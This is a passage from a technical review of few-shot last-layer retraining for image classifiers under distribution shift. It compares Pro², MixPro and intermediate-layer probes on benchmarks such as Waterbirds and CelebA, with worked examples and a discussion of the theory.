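The number of groups matters too. Each class in UrbanCars has four groups, so two labels per class cover at most half of them. If the target is balanced, a random sample of eight labels per class includes all eight groups 39% of the time, and a sample of 16 per class does so 92% of the time. On Waterbirds, eight labels per class are nearly always enough. Delzer and Bender point out that adding classes or spurious features also shrinks DFR's balanced subsets, because it splits the same data into smaller groups, and the few examples left in each group may not represent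 that group well.

### The network and the number of classes

With few target labels, accuracy depends heavily on the frozen network. Xue and colleagues report that their ResNet-50 did much worse without training on the source data, while the ViT-L/16 didn't need that training. Chen and colleagues compared five pretrained networks using Pro² and found that accuracy improved with the quality of the network.

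*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* uses few labels from the source data instead of the target. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues fitted new classifiers on the frozen features of two CLIP networks, then tested them on source and shifted images. The table gives accuracy averaged over several sample sizes.

| Dataset | CLIP ResNet-50, source / shifted | CLIP ViT-B/16, source / shifted |
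|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.9% / 11.2% | 50.8% / 27.5% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 18.0% / 14.2% | 23.8% / 19.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 70.2% / 64.4% | 84.9% / 77.3% |

Only the ImageNet samples, with 1 to about 13 images per class, are comparable to the few-shot setting here. The smallest Camelyon17 sample has 1,500 images per class, so the 13-point gap between the networks on its shifted images is probably due more to differences in their features than to a shortage of labels.

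Accuracy on FMOW is probably low because CLIP's features are less suited to telling apart types of land use in satellite images. The number of classes is a less likely explanation. FMOW has 62 classes and Living-17 has only 17, but a smaller CLIP network averaged 50.8% on the source images of ImageNet, which has 1,000. The sample sizes are not identical, but the ImageNet result shows that a large number of classes does not rule out good accuracy with few labels.

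How the new layer was fitted mattered less in the smallest samples. With another network, a small ViT, Singh and colleagues compared logistic regression with a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. On ImageNet source images, logistic regression scored 59.0% and the averaging classifier scored 57.5%. This fits the prediction from the worked example that, with very few labels, a fitted classifier ends up close to one that averages the examples. On Camelyon17, with far more labels, the averaging classifier scored about 7 points higher than logistic regression on source images.

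### Shuffled backgrounds on ImageNet-9

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of label count at a much larger scale, with up to 45,000 images. They used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, and took features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Because the network's original last layer predicts a different set of classes, they had to refit it even for the baseline, using all 45,000 ordinary training images.

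The baseline classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but only 86% on a random background taken from another image. Refitting the last layer on random subsets of images with shuffled backgrounds, either alone or with an equal number of ordinary images, significantly improved accuracy on shuffled, black and painted backgrounds. Including ordinary images kept accuracy on ordinary test images almost unchanged. On ImageNet-R, where the shift is mostly not in the background, the improvement was small even with all 45,000 shuffled images.

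They also replaced the background of each test image in seven ways and checked whether the prediction changed. It stayed the same in 87.5% of cases for the baseline, 92.4% after a refit on shuffled images, and 93.1% after a refit on both kinds.

The baseline was weak because the background still helped to predict the object in its labelled images, not because it had too few labels. It had 45,000 labels for about 18,000 weights, and more images of the same kind would have done little to help. A label count is therefore informative only together with the make-up of the labelled set, as Hill and colleagues also found when they varied group balance.

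### What "breaks down" amounts to

In most of these results, accuracy falls with fewer labels but does not break down. On Living-17, plain retraining lost about 12 points with one label per class and almost nothing with five. The exception is FMOW, where accuracy with one label per class was 17.5%, which is half the accuracy with five but still about eleven times chance.

The losses also vary from one sample to the next. For plain retraining on Living-17 with one label per class, Chen and colleagues give a standard error of 0.9 points over ten runs. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a single run could easily land between 82% and 92%. The caption of the results table calls these figures standard errors, but the appendix refers to standard deviations. If the appendix is right, the runs varied much less. With five labels per class, the implied standard deviation falls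 below 1 point. At two labels per class, Pro² beat plain retraining by 0.7 points on average, which is within the noise of ten runs, so a single sample can't be expected to show the difference.

Both studies measured average accuracy on each target, so the loss in the worst group was probably larger. In the worked example, where the target is balanced, cutting the labels from 16 to four lowers average accuracy from 90% to 77% and worst-group accuracy from 85% to 69%. These figures are means over all possible samples.

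Theory can err in the other direction and make plain retraining look worse than it is. Xue and colleagues derive an exact formula for the squared error of a classifier trained on a mixture of source and target features. Plain retraining is the special case with no source data. In the notation of the worked example, write $\nu=s^2/m$ for the noise variance per target example and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The formula then simplifies to

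$$w_c=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_c^2+\nu+\lambda},\qquad w_s=0,\qquad \text{squared error}=(1-w_c)^2+\sigma_c^2w_c^2 .$$

With a core variance of 0.25 and a negligible penalty, the squared error rises from 0.20 without noise to 0.71 at $\nu=5$, but accuracy stays at 97.7%. The noise shrinks the core weight, which makes every score smaller without changing its sign.

This happens because the formula describes a limit in which the number of target labels grows without bound and the number of features grows even faster. In that limit, chance correlations disappear and the memorised noise no longer affects new examples. With only a few labels and a finite number of features, chance correlations and memorised noise still cause mistakes. Squared error does rise, but it does not measure how many examples the classifier gets wrong.

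### When the original layer does better

Neither study includes the source-trained last layer as a baseline, so their results do not directly show when retraining it with few labels is worse than leaving it unchanged. Retraining was worse when LaBonte and colleagues refitted the layer on samples without minority examples.

On a group-balanced target, the original layer is also harder to beat than its worst-group accuracy suggests. On Waterbirds, the ERM network of Kirichenko and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and an average accuracy, weighted by training proportions, of 98.1%. Its error was therefore at most 25.1% in any group, and the high average means it made very few errors in the two large groups, so its accuracy on a group-balanced target was at least about 87%. The same calculation for CelebA gives at least 79%.

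A retrained layer has to exceed these figures to improve average accuracy on a balanced target. In the worked example, it would fall short of 87% with four labels and exceed it with 16. The crossover on Waterbirds could come at a different number of labels, because the example does not model that dataset specifically. Retraining might also raise worst-group accuracy while lowering the average, and the better choice would then depend on which errors matter more.

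For targets close to the source data, more direct evidence favours the original layer. Chen and colleagues varied the number of feature directions that Pro² keeps. With a single direction, the method amounts to a linear classifier trained on the source data, and the target labels can only rescale its scores or move its threshold. With all 1,024 directions, the new layer can use every feature, as in plain retraining. On the spurious targets of Waterbirds and CelebA, the single direction gave the best accuracy, and learning anything more from the target labels added noise but no useful information.

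The result reverses when the shift is severe. On the minority-only targets, accuracy was highest with many directions and many labels. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated data with 20 features. A single source-trained direction was best at every sample size when there was no shift, but using all 20 was best under the most severe shift. Keeping too few directions under that shift lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. This is far more than plain retraining lost to a shortage of labels on Living-17, and far more than the measured lower limit of its loss on FMOW.

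## Using source data to steady the last layer

A handful of target labels cannot determine a thousand or more weights, but the source data usually include thousands of labels for the same task. Two methods from 2023 use those labels to reduce estimation error while leaving the features unchanged. Pro² ("project and probe") uses the source data to choose a few directions in feature space, then fits the target classifier on those directions alone. MixPro ("mix and probe") averages source and target feature vectors and fits the classifier on the averages.

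### Pro²: a few directions chosen with source labels

The method of Chen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Use the source data to find the direction $\Pi_1$ in feature space that best predicts the source labels.
2. Find the next best direction $\Pi_2$ that is at right angles to $\Pi_1$. Continue in the same way until there are $d$ directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
3. Replace the $D$ features of each target example with its $d$ coordinates along these directions.
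4. Fit a linear classifier on the $d$ coordinates, using only the target labels.

For $n$ source examples and a loss $\ell$, the second step solves

$$\Pi_i=\arg\min_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(v^\top\phi(x_j),\,y_j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\perp\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_{i-1}.$$

The earlier example, with one bird feature, one background feature and 2,000 noise features, shows why this can help. If 95% of the source birds are on a matching background, a least-squares fit gives a first direction, scaled to length 1, with weights of 0.65 on the bird and 0.76 on the background. The second direction has weights of 0.76 and −0.65. Neither puts any weight on the noise, because there are enough source data to establish that the noise does not predict the label. A classifier on these two directions can therefore combine bird and background in any proportion but cannot memorise the noise.

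With four target labels and the averaging classifier from before, accuracy on a balanced target depends on the number of directions as follows:

| Directions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 68% |
| 2 | 92% |
| All 2,002 | 77% |

With a single direction, the classifier keeps the reliance on the background that it learned from the source data, and target labels cannot remove it. Two directions are enough to represent the best classifier, which reaches 97.7%. The remaining gap of about 6 points comes from chance correlation between bird and background in a sample of four, which Pro² does not reduce.

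### The bound

Chen and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off. Let $w^*$ be the best linear classifier for the target on all $D$ features, $\hat w_d$ the classifier that Pro² fits on $d$ directions with $m$ target examples, and $P_d$ the projection onto those directions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constant factors,

$$L_T(\hat w_d)-L_T(w^*)\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\|(I-P_d)\,w^*\|}_{\text{bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt d+B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt m}}_{\text{variance}},$$

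where $B$ is the largest possible loss on one example. The bias term is the length of the part of $w^*$ that lies outside the chosen directions, so it measures how much the target classifier loses when the other directions are gone. In the worked example it is 0.76 with one direction and zero with two. Under a more severe shift, $w^*$ usually has more of its length outside the first few source directions, and it takes more directions to bring the bias down.

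The main part of the variance term is $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 16 target examples, it is $\sqrt{4/16}=0.5$ for four directions and $\sqrt{1024/16}=8$ for all 1,024 features of the network that Chen and colleagues used. Reducing the 8 to 0.5 would take 4,096 target examples.

These numbers are useful only for comparing values of $d$. A bound of 8 on the excess error is uninformative because the error rate cannot exceed 1, and plain last-layer retraining does far better on real features than such a bound suggests. The proof also has a gap, because it needs the projected feature vectors to have length of order $\sqrt d$ but assumes only that each original feature is bounded, which guarantees only order $\sqrt D$. The bound holds if the coordinates along the chosen directions are also bounded.

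The choice of directions matters as much as their number. For $d$ random directions, the bias term shrinks only as $\sqrt{1-d/D}$, so 256 random directions out of 1,024 still leave out 87% of the length of $w^*$.

### What Pro² gains

With one label per class, Pro² reached 91.2% on Living-17 and 20.2% on FMOW, about 4 and 3 points more than plain retraining. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA can be much larger. The 2024 conference version of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives exact figures and adds a baseline missing from the 2023 version, the same network trained on source data with no target labels. The table shows average accuracy on each target with 2 or 32 target labels per class.

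| Target | Source data only | Plain retraining, 2 | Pro², 2 | Plain retraining, 32 | Pro², 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, spurious | 97.6% | 88.3% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds, balanced | 86.1% | 82.4% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds, minority-only | 75.1% | 83.2% | 91.0% | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, spurious | 97.8% | 94.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| CelebA, balanced | 59.9% | 60.1% | 77.4% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
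| CelebA, minority-only | 22.6% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 94.5% | 93.4% |

The gains are largest on the balanced targets, at 12 points on Waterbirds and 17 on CelebA with two labels per class. On balanced Waterbirds, Pro² with 4 labels in total did as well as plain retraining with 256, which reached 94.0%. On balanced CelebA, it came within a point of plain retraining with 256.

Comparison with the new baseline also shows when plain retraining does harm. On balanced Waterbirds, retraining with two labels per class was 4 points worse than using no target labels. It matched the no-label result at about eight labels per class, where it reached 86.8%. On the spurious Waterbirds target, it was still worse at 128 labels per class. But on minority-only CelebA, two labels per class raised accuracy by more than 60 points, because the source classifier was wrong about most of those faces.

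On the minority-only targets, plain retraining scored 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than Pro² at 8 and 32 labels per class on Waterbirds and at 32 on CelebA. The bound predicts roughly this, since discarding directions helps little when the shift is severe and labels are less scarce. For the same reason, the best number of directions rises with the severity of the shift.

The four-way collages test severe shifts more directly. Each collage contains a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and only one of them still predicts the label in each target. A classifier trained on source data alone reached 75.9% when only the handwritten digit was predictive, 71.8% for the photograph and 61.3% for the clothing. Pro² reached 98.0%, 90.9% and 85.0% on the same targets. The photograph and clothing targets needed more directions than milder shifts did, presumably because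 the first directions relied on parts of the collage that are easier to classify. On Camelyon17 tissue images from a new hospital, Pro² improved on the source-only classifier by 0.4 points. The shift had reduced that classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 93.7% on the source hospitals to 93.1% on the new one, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

For all of the Pro² figures, Chen and colleagues also used their large labelled target set to choose $d$ from six values between 1 and 1,024. The largest value keeps every feature, as plain retraining does, so part of Pro²'s advantage could come from having six classifiers to choose from instead of one.

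The paper is also not entirely clear about which network it used. It mostly calls the network CLIP, but for the source-only comparison it describes "the same" network as a ViT-L/16 with SWAG weights. The SWAG version it specifies was pretrained on hashtagged photographs and then trained on ImageNet. If the Living-17 features came from those weights, the network had already seen labelled examples of the target subtypes, which would make the high few-shot accuracy on that dataset less surprising.

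### Why the source labels and the right angles matter

Reducing the number of features is not enough by itself. With two labels per class on balanced Waterbirds, a random projection reached 82.9%, about the same as the 82.4% of plain retraining. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the features vary most and ignores labels, reached 81.5%. On balanced CelebA the two scored 59.2% and 61.4%, against 60.1% for plain retraining. So nearly all of the gain of Pro² comes from using source labels to choose the directions. (The comparison with principal component analysis lists Pro² at 91.8% on this Waterbirds target, where the main results have 94.1%. The gap is far larger than the stated errors, and the paper does not explain it, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.)

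Keeping the directions at right angles prevents the method from finding the same one repeatedly. Without this constraint, every direction is fitted to the same problem and tends towards the same solution, which on Waterbirds relies on the background. Chen and colleagues tested the method without the constraint and found it sufficient for some mild shifts, but under severe shifts it often learned only the shortcut.

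To check what the directions contain on Waterbirds, they also fitted one reference classifier on target images where the background matches the bird and another on images where it does not. They then measured how much of each classifier lay outside the first $k$ directions. The earliest directions resembled the first classifier more, but a small number of directions captured both. Capturing both with random directions took many more. The second classifier represents the bird feature imperfectly, since it can use the background in reverse. Still, a set of directions that captures both classifiers can probably separate bird from background.

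Right angles are not the only way to get variety. Teney and colleagues had earlier proposed training many models on the source data with a penalty on the similarity of their gradients with respect to the input. For linear models $h_i(z)=\theta_i^\top z$ that gradient is just the weight vector, so, as Xue and colleagues point out, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\;\sum_{i}\frac1n\sum_j \ell(\theta_i^\top z_j,y_j)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\theta_i^\top\theta_j .$$

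This method is close to Pro², but it uses a penalty instead of requiring exact right angles. Chen and colleagues found that Pro² did better on average on three of four datasets, especially with more target data, and that the penalty method fell short under severe shifts. But Xue and colleagues found that the penalty method generally beat Pro², and suggest that its flexibility helps. They trained 96 models and used the target labels to fit a linear classifier on the models' outputs, because the original method did not specify how to use such labels. The results may therefore differ partly because the two teams adapted the method differently.

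Two other diversity methods, D-BAT and DivDis, use unlabelled target data. With two labels per class, D-BAT reached 90.1% on balanced Waterbirds and 76.7% on balanced CelebA, DivDis reached 89.5% and 76.2%, and Pro² reached 91.8% and 76.5%. Several ways of finding varied, predictive directions thus seem to give most of the benefit, and the advantage of Pro² is mainly that it takes little compute and needs no unlabelled target data. Once the features were stored, nearly 30,000 of its training runs took less than a day on four ordinary processors.

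### MixPro: averaging source and target features

Pro² never looks at the target when it chooses directions. MixPro brings the target examples in from the start. For every source example, Xue and colleagues pick a random target example with the same label and average the two feature vectors:

$$\tilde z_i=(1-s)\,\phi(x_i^{S})+s\,\phi(x_{j(i)}^{T}),\qquad \tilde y_i=y_i .$$

They then fit an ordinary linear classifier on the mixed vectors. Here $s$ is the weight on the target, between 0 and 1, and no longer the size of the noise. Suppose the source image is a waterbird on water, the target image is a waterbird on land, and $s=0.4$:

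| | Bird | Background | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source vector | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Target vector | 1.2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Mixed vector | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The mixed vector keeps the label "waterbird". Its bird feature is about as strong as before because the two images have similar values for it, while the backgrounds mostly cancel. If the target image had had a water background, the background feature would have stayed at 1.

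At $s=0$ the method trains only on source data. At $s=1$ it trains only on copies of the target examples, which amounts to plain last-layer retraining.

Between these extremes, mixing makes the target noise harder to memorise. With two target labels per class on Waterbirds, each target landbird appears in about 1,840 mixed vectors and each target waterbird in about 560. The classifier can still recognise a target image by its noise, but at $s=0.4$ that noise has only 40% of its original strength. The classifier needs 2.5 times the weight to get the same score from it, which makes a penalty on the squared weights 6.25 times as large. The source noise differs in every vector, so there is too much of it to memorise.

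Mixup, an older method, also averages pairs of examples, but it draws the weight at random each time and mixes labels from different classes. MixPro fixes the weight $s$ for each dataset and pairs only examples of the same class. A random weight that averages one half would give source and target equal influence whatever the shift, which is often the wrong balance.

### The best mixing weight

The worked example can show how the best $s$ depends on the data. For the averaging classifier, mixing the features is the same as taking a weighted average of a source-trained classifier and a target-trained one. If $\rho$ is the average of $a\cdot y$ in the source data and $r$ is the same average in the target sample, the weight on the background is

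$$b=(1-s)\,\rho+s\,r,$$

and the variance from memorised noise is $s^2$ times what it was before. With four target labels it was 1.25, so accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1\pm b}{\sqrt{0.25+1.25\,s^2}}\right),$$

with the plus sign for matching backgrounds and the minus sign for mismatched ones. Raising $s$ reduces the reliance on the source shortcut but lets in more noise and more chance correlation. The table gives accuracy on a balanced target, averaged over all possible target samples. "95% matching" means that 95% of source birds are on the background that suits them, so $\rho=0.9$.

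| $s$ | 4 labels, 95% matching | 4 labels, 80% matching | 16 labels, 95% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source only) | 79% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 84% | 92% |
| 1 (target only) | 77% | 77% | 90% |

With four labels and a strong shortcut, the best values of $s$ are between 0.3 and 0.5, and they beat both extremes by at least 7 points. The best $s$ is lower when the shortcut is weaker, because the source data are then more reliable. It rises to about 0.7 with 16 labels, because the larger target sample is more reliable, but the gain over plain retraining is then only 2 points.

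Xue and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions from their exact formula for squared error, in which the best $s$ rises with the strength of the source shortcut and falls as the noise per target example grows. Using ResNet-50 features, they confirmed on three real datasets that the best $s$ falls when there are fewer target labels.

However, the formula is weaker support for MixPro than it seems, because plain retraining already has the best possible accuracy in the limit it describes. An intermediate $s$ can therefore lower the squared error but not the number of mistakes. The support for better accuracy comes from small samples, as in the table above, and from the experiments.

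### What MixPro gains

MixPro beat the other methods fairly consistently in those experiments. Its lead averaged about 4 points with two or four labels per class, and its largest gain was 7 points. It was also the most consistent method with a ResNet-50 trained on the source data, and it kept its lead when Xue and colleagues tuned every method using only the few target labels.

They also compared it with methods that adjust the network itself. One of these, LCCS, adapts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network. On PACS, with sketches as the target, the two methods scored as follows:

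| Labels per class | LCCS | MixPro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 79.5% |

Changing more of the network gave no advantage here, even with ten labels per class. This result comes from one dataset and one network, so it is weak evidence about such methods in general.

MixPro needs the source features during adaptation, but an organisation may no longer have them. Xue and colleagues therefore tested a version that stores only the average feature vector of each class. On Waterbirds, with two classes and 1,024 features per image, this means storing 2,048 numbers instead of nearly 5 million. This version did slightly worse than full MixPro but better than all the other methods.

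The averaging classifier helps explain why so little is lost. From the source data, it uses only the class means, so replacing every source vector with its class mean would leave it unchanged. A fitted classifier can also use how the source features vary around those means to identify directions that are mostly noise. The small difference between the two versions suggests that this variation is less useful than the means, at least on these datasets. Full MixPro does not need all the source data either, since a random 20,000 source images were enough for very high accuracy on Camelyon17.

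### A feature with no use in the source data

Xue and colleagues object that Pro² can throw away what the target needs. If a feature does not predict the source labels, the source data give no reason to keep it, even if it turns out to be essential later. They make the point with three directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, at right angles to each other:

| | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
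| Source | carries the label in half of the examples | carries the label in the other half | small noise |
| Target | small noise | carries the label in half of the examples | carries the label in the other half |

The argument against Pro² runs as follows:

1. On the source data the best direction is $v_1+v_2$, which gives the correct score for every example.
2. No direction at right angles to $v_1+v_2$ predicts the source labels at all. In the proof, the remaining directions therefore shrink to zero.
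3. Half of the target examples carry their label only along $v_3$, and the classifier no longer has access to it. It has to guess on those examples, so its accuracy is about 75%.

MixPro avoids the problem. Give all three directions a weight of 1. In any mixed vector, the source part contributes $(1-s)y$ and the target part contributes $sy$, and the sum is $y$ whichever directions carried the label. The theorem states that, when the noise is small and the source data are unlimited, the squared error of Pro² on the target stays at or above about 0.5, while that of MixPro is at most

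$$\Big(\sigma+O\big(\sqrt{\log m/m}\big)\Big)^2,$$

which goes to zero as the noise $\sigma$ shrinks and the number of target examples $m$ grows.

The second step depends on whether a direction can shrink to zero. Chen and colleagues describe their directions as having length 1, which rules this out. The second direction would then be the one that does the least damage to the source predictions, which is $v_3$ when the noise is small. Pro² with two directions could then learn the same weights as MixPro and solve the example. But the code printed in their appendix doesn't reset each direction's length to 1, so a useless direction can shrink during training, much as the proof assumes. Using such a direction then incurs a large penalty on the squared weights, even if the direction never disappears completely.

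The example also gives no reason to prefer MixPro over plain retraining. When the noise is small, a few target examples reveal $v_2$ and $v_3$ without the source data. If no example in the sample uses $v_3$, which has a 1 in 16 chance with four examples, MixPro cannot learn $v_3$ either.

The evidence from real data is mixed. In tests by Xue and colleagues, Pro² fell behind the other methods on minority-only targets and did less well overall when the target was an entirely new domain, as the objection predicts. Results from Chen and colleagues agree only partly. Pro² lost its advantage on minority-only targets as labels increased, but with two labels per class it was still 8 points ahead of plain retraining on Waterbirds and 4 ahead on CelebA.

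A poor result could also have causes other than lost information. Both teams allowed Pro² up to 1,024 directions, enough to keep every feature of the vision transformer. If it still did worse than plain retraining, the cause could be the shrunken directions or a poor choice of $d$. Waterbirds and CelebA also don't fit the example well, because the bird and the hair colour do predict the label in the source data. The objection should matter most for new domains and new subtypes. Yet Pro² gained 4 points on Living-17, where every target subtype is new, so the directions that separate broad animal classes evidently carried over.

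### What both methods depend on

Pro² and MixPro both fit a linear classifier on the frozen last-layer features, so neither can reduce its error below the representation error. In the Dominoes experiment, the network had learned almost nothing about vehicles, so better use of the source data would not have helped the classifier tell cars from trucks. Adding source data to the fit could also lower accuracy in that experiment, since the digit predicts every source label.

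Once Pro² has found its directions, it needs nothing else from the source and can reuse them for any number of targets. MixPro needs the source features or their class means, and a new fit for each target, but it can use the target examples to pick up a feature that looked useless in the source data.

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) apply some of these ideas to a somewhat different problem in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*. They replace the last layer with several classifiers that each compare an example with a representative point for every class. They train the classifiers to focus on different features and examples, without relying on group labels. On nine datasets, the ensemble often had better worst-group accuracy than the previous best methods. This supports the idea that variety in the last layer helps, though Chen and colleagues report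 average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) uses projection to remove class information from image features, which is nearly the opposite of its purpose in the similarly named Pro². The method does this using class descriptions from a text encoder, then trains a deliberately biased classifier on what remains. That classifier's output helps to identify minority examples, which the method uses to correct the final classifier.

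*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) assumes access to the full source records but only to counts and averages for subgroups of the target, the reverse of MixPro's class-mean version. It uses these target summaries to adjust a source-trained predictor. A hospital that cannot release individual scans might still be able to share such averages.

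## Classifying from earlier layers of the frozen network

Pro² and MixPro change how a new last layer uses its features. Fitting the new layer as a linear probe on the output of an earlier layer changes which features it gets, without altering any of the network's weights. The probe can then use any information that the later layers would discard or distort.

### Intermediate Layer Classifiers

Uselis and Oh call such a probe an Intermediate Layer Classifier. For the output of layer $l$ it is

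$$r_l(x)=(f_l\circ\dots\circ f_1)(x),\qquad \mathrm{ILC}_l(x)=W_l\,r_l(x)+b_l .$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a network trained on the source data with ERM, and freeze it. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Uselis and Oh used five networks per dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues had released.
2. Run the labelled examples through the network and record the output of each layer as one long vector.
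3. Fit a separate linear classifier on each layer's output, with an L1 penalty.
4. Choose the layer whose classifier is most accurate on other labelled target examples. The usual last-layer features are not among the candidates.
5. Cut the network off after the chosen layer. A new image passes through the layers up to that point and then through the linear classifier, so predictions also take less computation.

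They count eight layers in a ResNet: an initial convolution, its normalisation, a pooling step, four large blocks of convolutions, and a step that averages each feature over all positions in the image. Layer 8 outputs the usual last-layer features. The earlier outputs are much larger because they keep a separate value of each feature for every position. In a ResNet-50 with standard 224-pixel images, layer 8 has 2,048 features, layer 7 has 2,048 at each of 49 positions, or 100,352 in total, and layer 5 has about 400,000.

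### Gains with few target labels

Uselis and Oh fitted the probes on random fractions of the balanced held-out sets (532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA). They do not give the group sizes for MultiCelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Images in a 3% sample | Gain over last layer, 3% or less | Last layer, all labels | Earlier layer, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 15 | 5.7 points | 92.9% | 93.0% |
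| CelebA | 21 | 3.4 points | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | not given | 27.0 points | 76.4% | 79.6% |

Choosing the layer used the rest of the balanced labels, more than 500 on Waterbirds. The small samples were also not exactly balanced. A random draw of 15 Waterbirds images misses one of the four groups about 5% of the time.

With all the labels, the earlier layer leads by 0.1, 1.1 and 3.2 points, which is roughly how much lower its representation error is. (For MultiCelebA, another comparison in the paper gives 6.3 points, but there Uselis and Oh chose the layer by its accuracy on the test set.) Most of the earlier layer's advantage at 3% disappears as labels are added, so that advantage must come mainly from lower estimation error. On MultiCelebA, the earlier layer already reached 79.0% with a fifth of the labels, while the last layer was at 73.9%.

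This is surprising, because an earlier layer gives the classifier far more weights to estimate. But in the worked example, the number of features mattered less than what they contained. One possibility is that training on the source data makes the background stronger in the late layers. Suppose the background feature is scaled by a factor $\gamma$. The averaging classifier then gives it $\gamma$ times the weight and multiplies that weight by a feature $\gamma$ times as large, so a chance correlation $r$ shifts the score by $\gamma^2 r$. With the typical correlation for each sample size, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is:

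| Scale of the background | 16 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 97% |
| 1 | 84% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% |

A layer that encodes the background more weakly would therefore help a lot with 16 labels and very little with 400, which resembles the measured pattern. Uselis and Oh did not measure how strongly each layer encodes the background, so this explanation is untested.

### Depth or pooling

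Uselis and Oh report that layer 7 consistently beats layer 8. In a ResNet, the only step between them is the final averaging, which is linear and has no trained weights. A classifier that gives a feature the weight $w$ at layer 8 is therefore identical to one that gives it $w/49$ at each of the 49 positions in layer 7. So the best linear classifier on layer 7 can never be worse than the best one on layer 8, whatever the network has learned.

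Pooling seems to matter most on Waterbirds. With probes fitted only on source data, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% at layer 8 and 86.7% at layer 7, and choosing the best layer in each run gave 87.1%. Nearly all of the gain comes from skipping the averaging step. A classifier on the unpooled features can give more weight to the centre of the image, where the bird tends to be. This may be useful for pasted birds, but it would help less with objects that can appear anywhere.

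On other data, depth itself makes a difference. Uselis and Oh used CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to small photographs from ten classes, to check whether the number of features explains their results. They reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to its 512 most variable directions and fitted the probes again:

| Layer | Features | Accuracy | Accuracy with 512 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
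| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 is still the best when all layers have the same number of features, and accuracy drops most between layers 6 and 7, where the last block of trained convolutions is. Making the probe on layer 8 more flexible by adding a hidden layer of 512 units raised its accuracy by less than one point, which left it almost 5 points below a linear probe on layer 6. The last block seems to lose information about corrupted images, or at least to make it hard to extract.

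The best layer varies between datasets. Layer 6 did well on MultiCelebA with target labels, and layer 5 did well on CelebA without them. Hair colour is a simple visual property, so a fairly early layer may already represent it well. Even for the same type of corruption, the best layer often differed between CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### Fitting the probe on source data alone

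Uselis and Oh also fitted probes without any target examples, using only the imbalanced data on which the network had trained. They call this setting zero-shot, although they still used a labelled held-out set to choose the layer. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Original network | New last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
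| MultiCelebA | – | 20.8% | 46.0% |

On CelebA, the earlier layer gives a gain of 26 points, compared with about 1 point when both probes use all the target labels. A balanced fit on the last-layer features reaches 88.6%, so they must contain most of what the task needs. The source data distort the classifier's weights much more at layer 8 than at an earlier layer.

The results are close to those of Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified. That method reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Correct-N-Contrast, which also trains a specialised network, reached 88.5% and 88.8% on the same datasets. Target labels still help, raising the earlier-layer probe's score by about 8 points on CelebA and 34 on MultiCelebA.

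### Distance between old and new examples

Uselis and Oh suggest a cause already proposed for the weaker results with reused training data: in feature space, new minority examples land far from the old ones that the network trained on. They place the problem in the late layers, which may have memorised the few minority examples, and measure it with a sensitivity score. For two sets of examples $A$ and $B$, let the distance at layer $l$ be the average squared distance over all pairs:

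$$\mathrm{dist}_l(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\|r_l(a)-r_l(b)\|^2 .$$

If $A_g$ holds the examples of group $g$ used to fit the probe and $B_g$ holds its test examples, the score is

$$\mathrm{sens}_l=\left|\,1-\frac{\mathrm{dist}_l(A_g,B_g)}{\mathrm{dist}_l(A_g,A_g)}\right| .$$

A score of 0 means that the new examples are as far from the old ones as the old ones are from each other.

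Take a layer with a single feature. Two old examples have the values 0 and 2, and two new ones have 1 and 3.

1. The squared distances among the old examples, counting each example paired with itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 2.
2. The squared distances between old and new are 1, 9, 1 and 1, with an average of 3.
3. The score is $|1-3/2|=0.5$.

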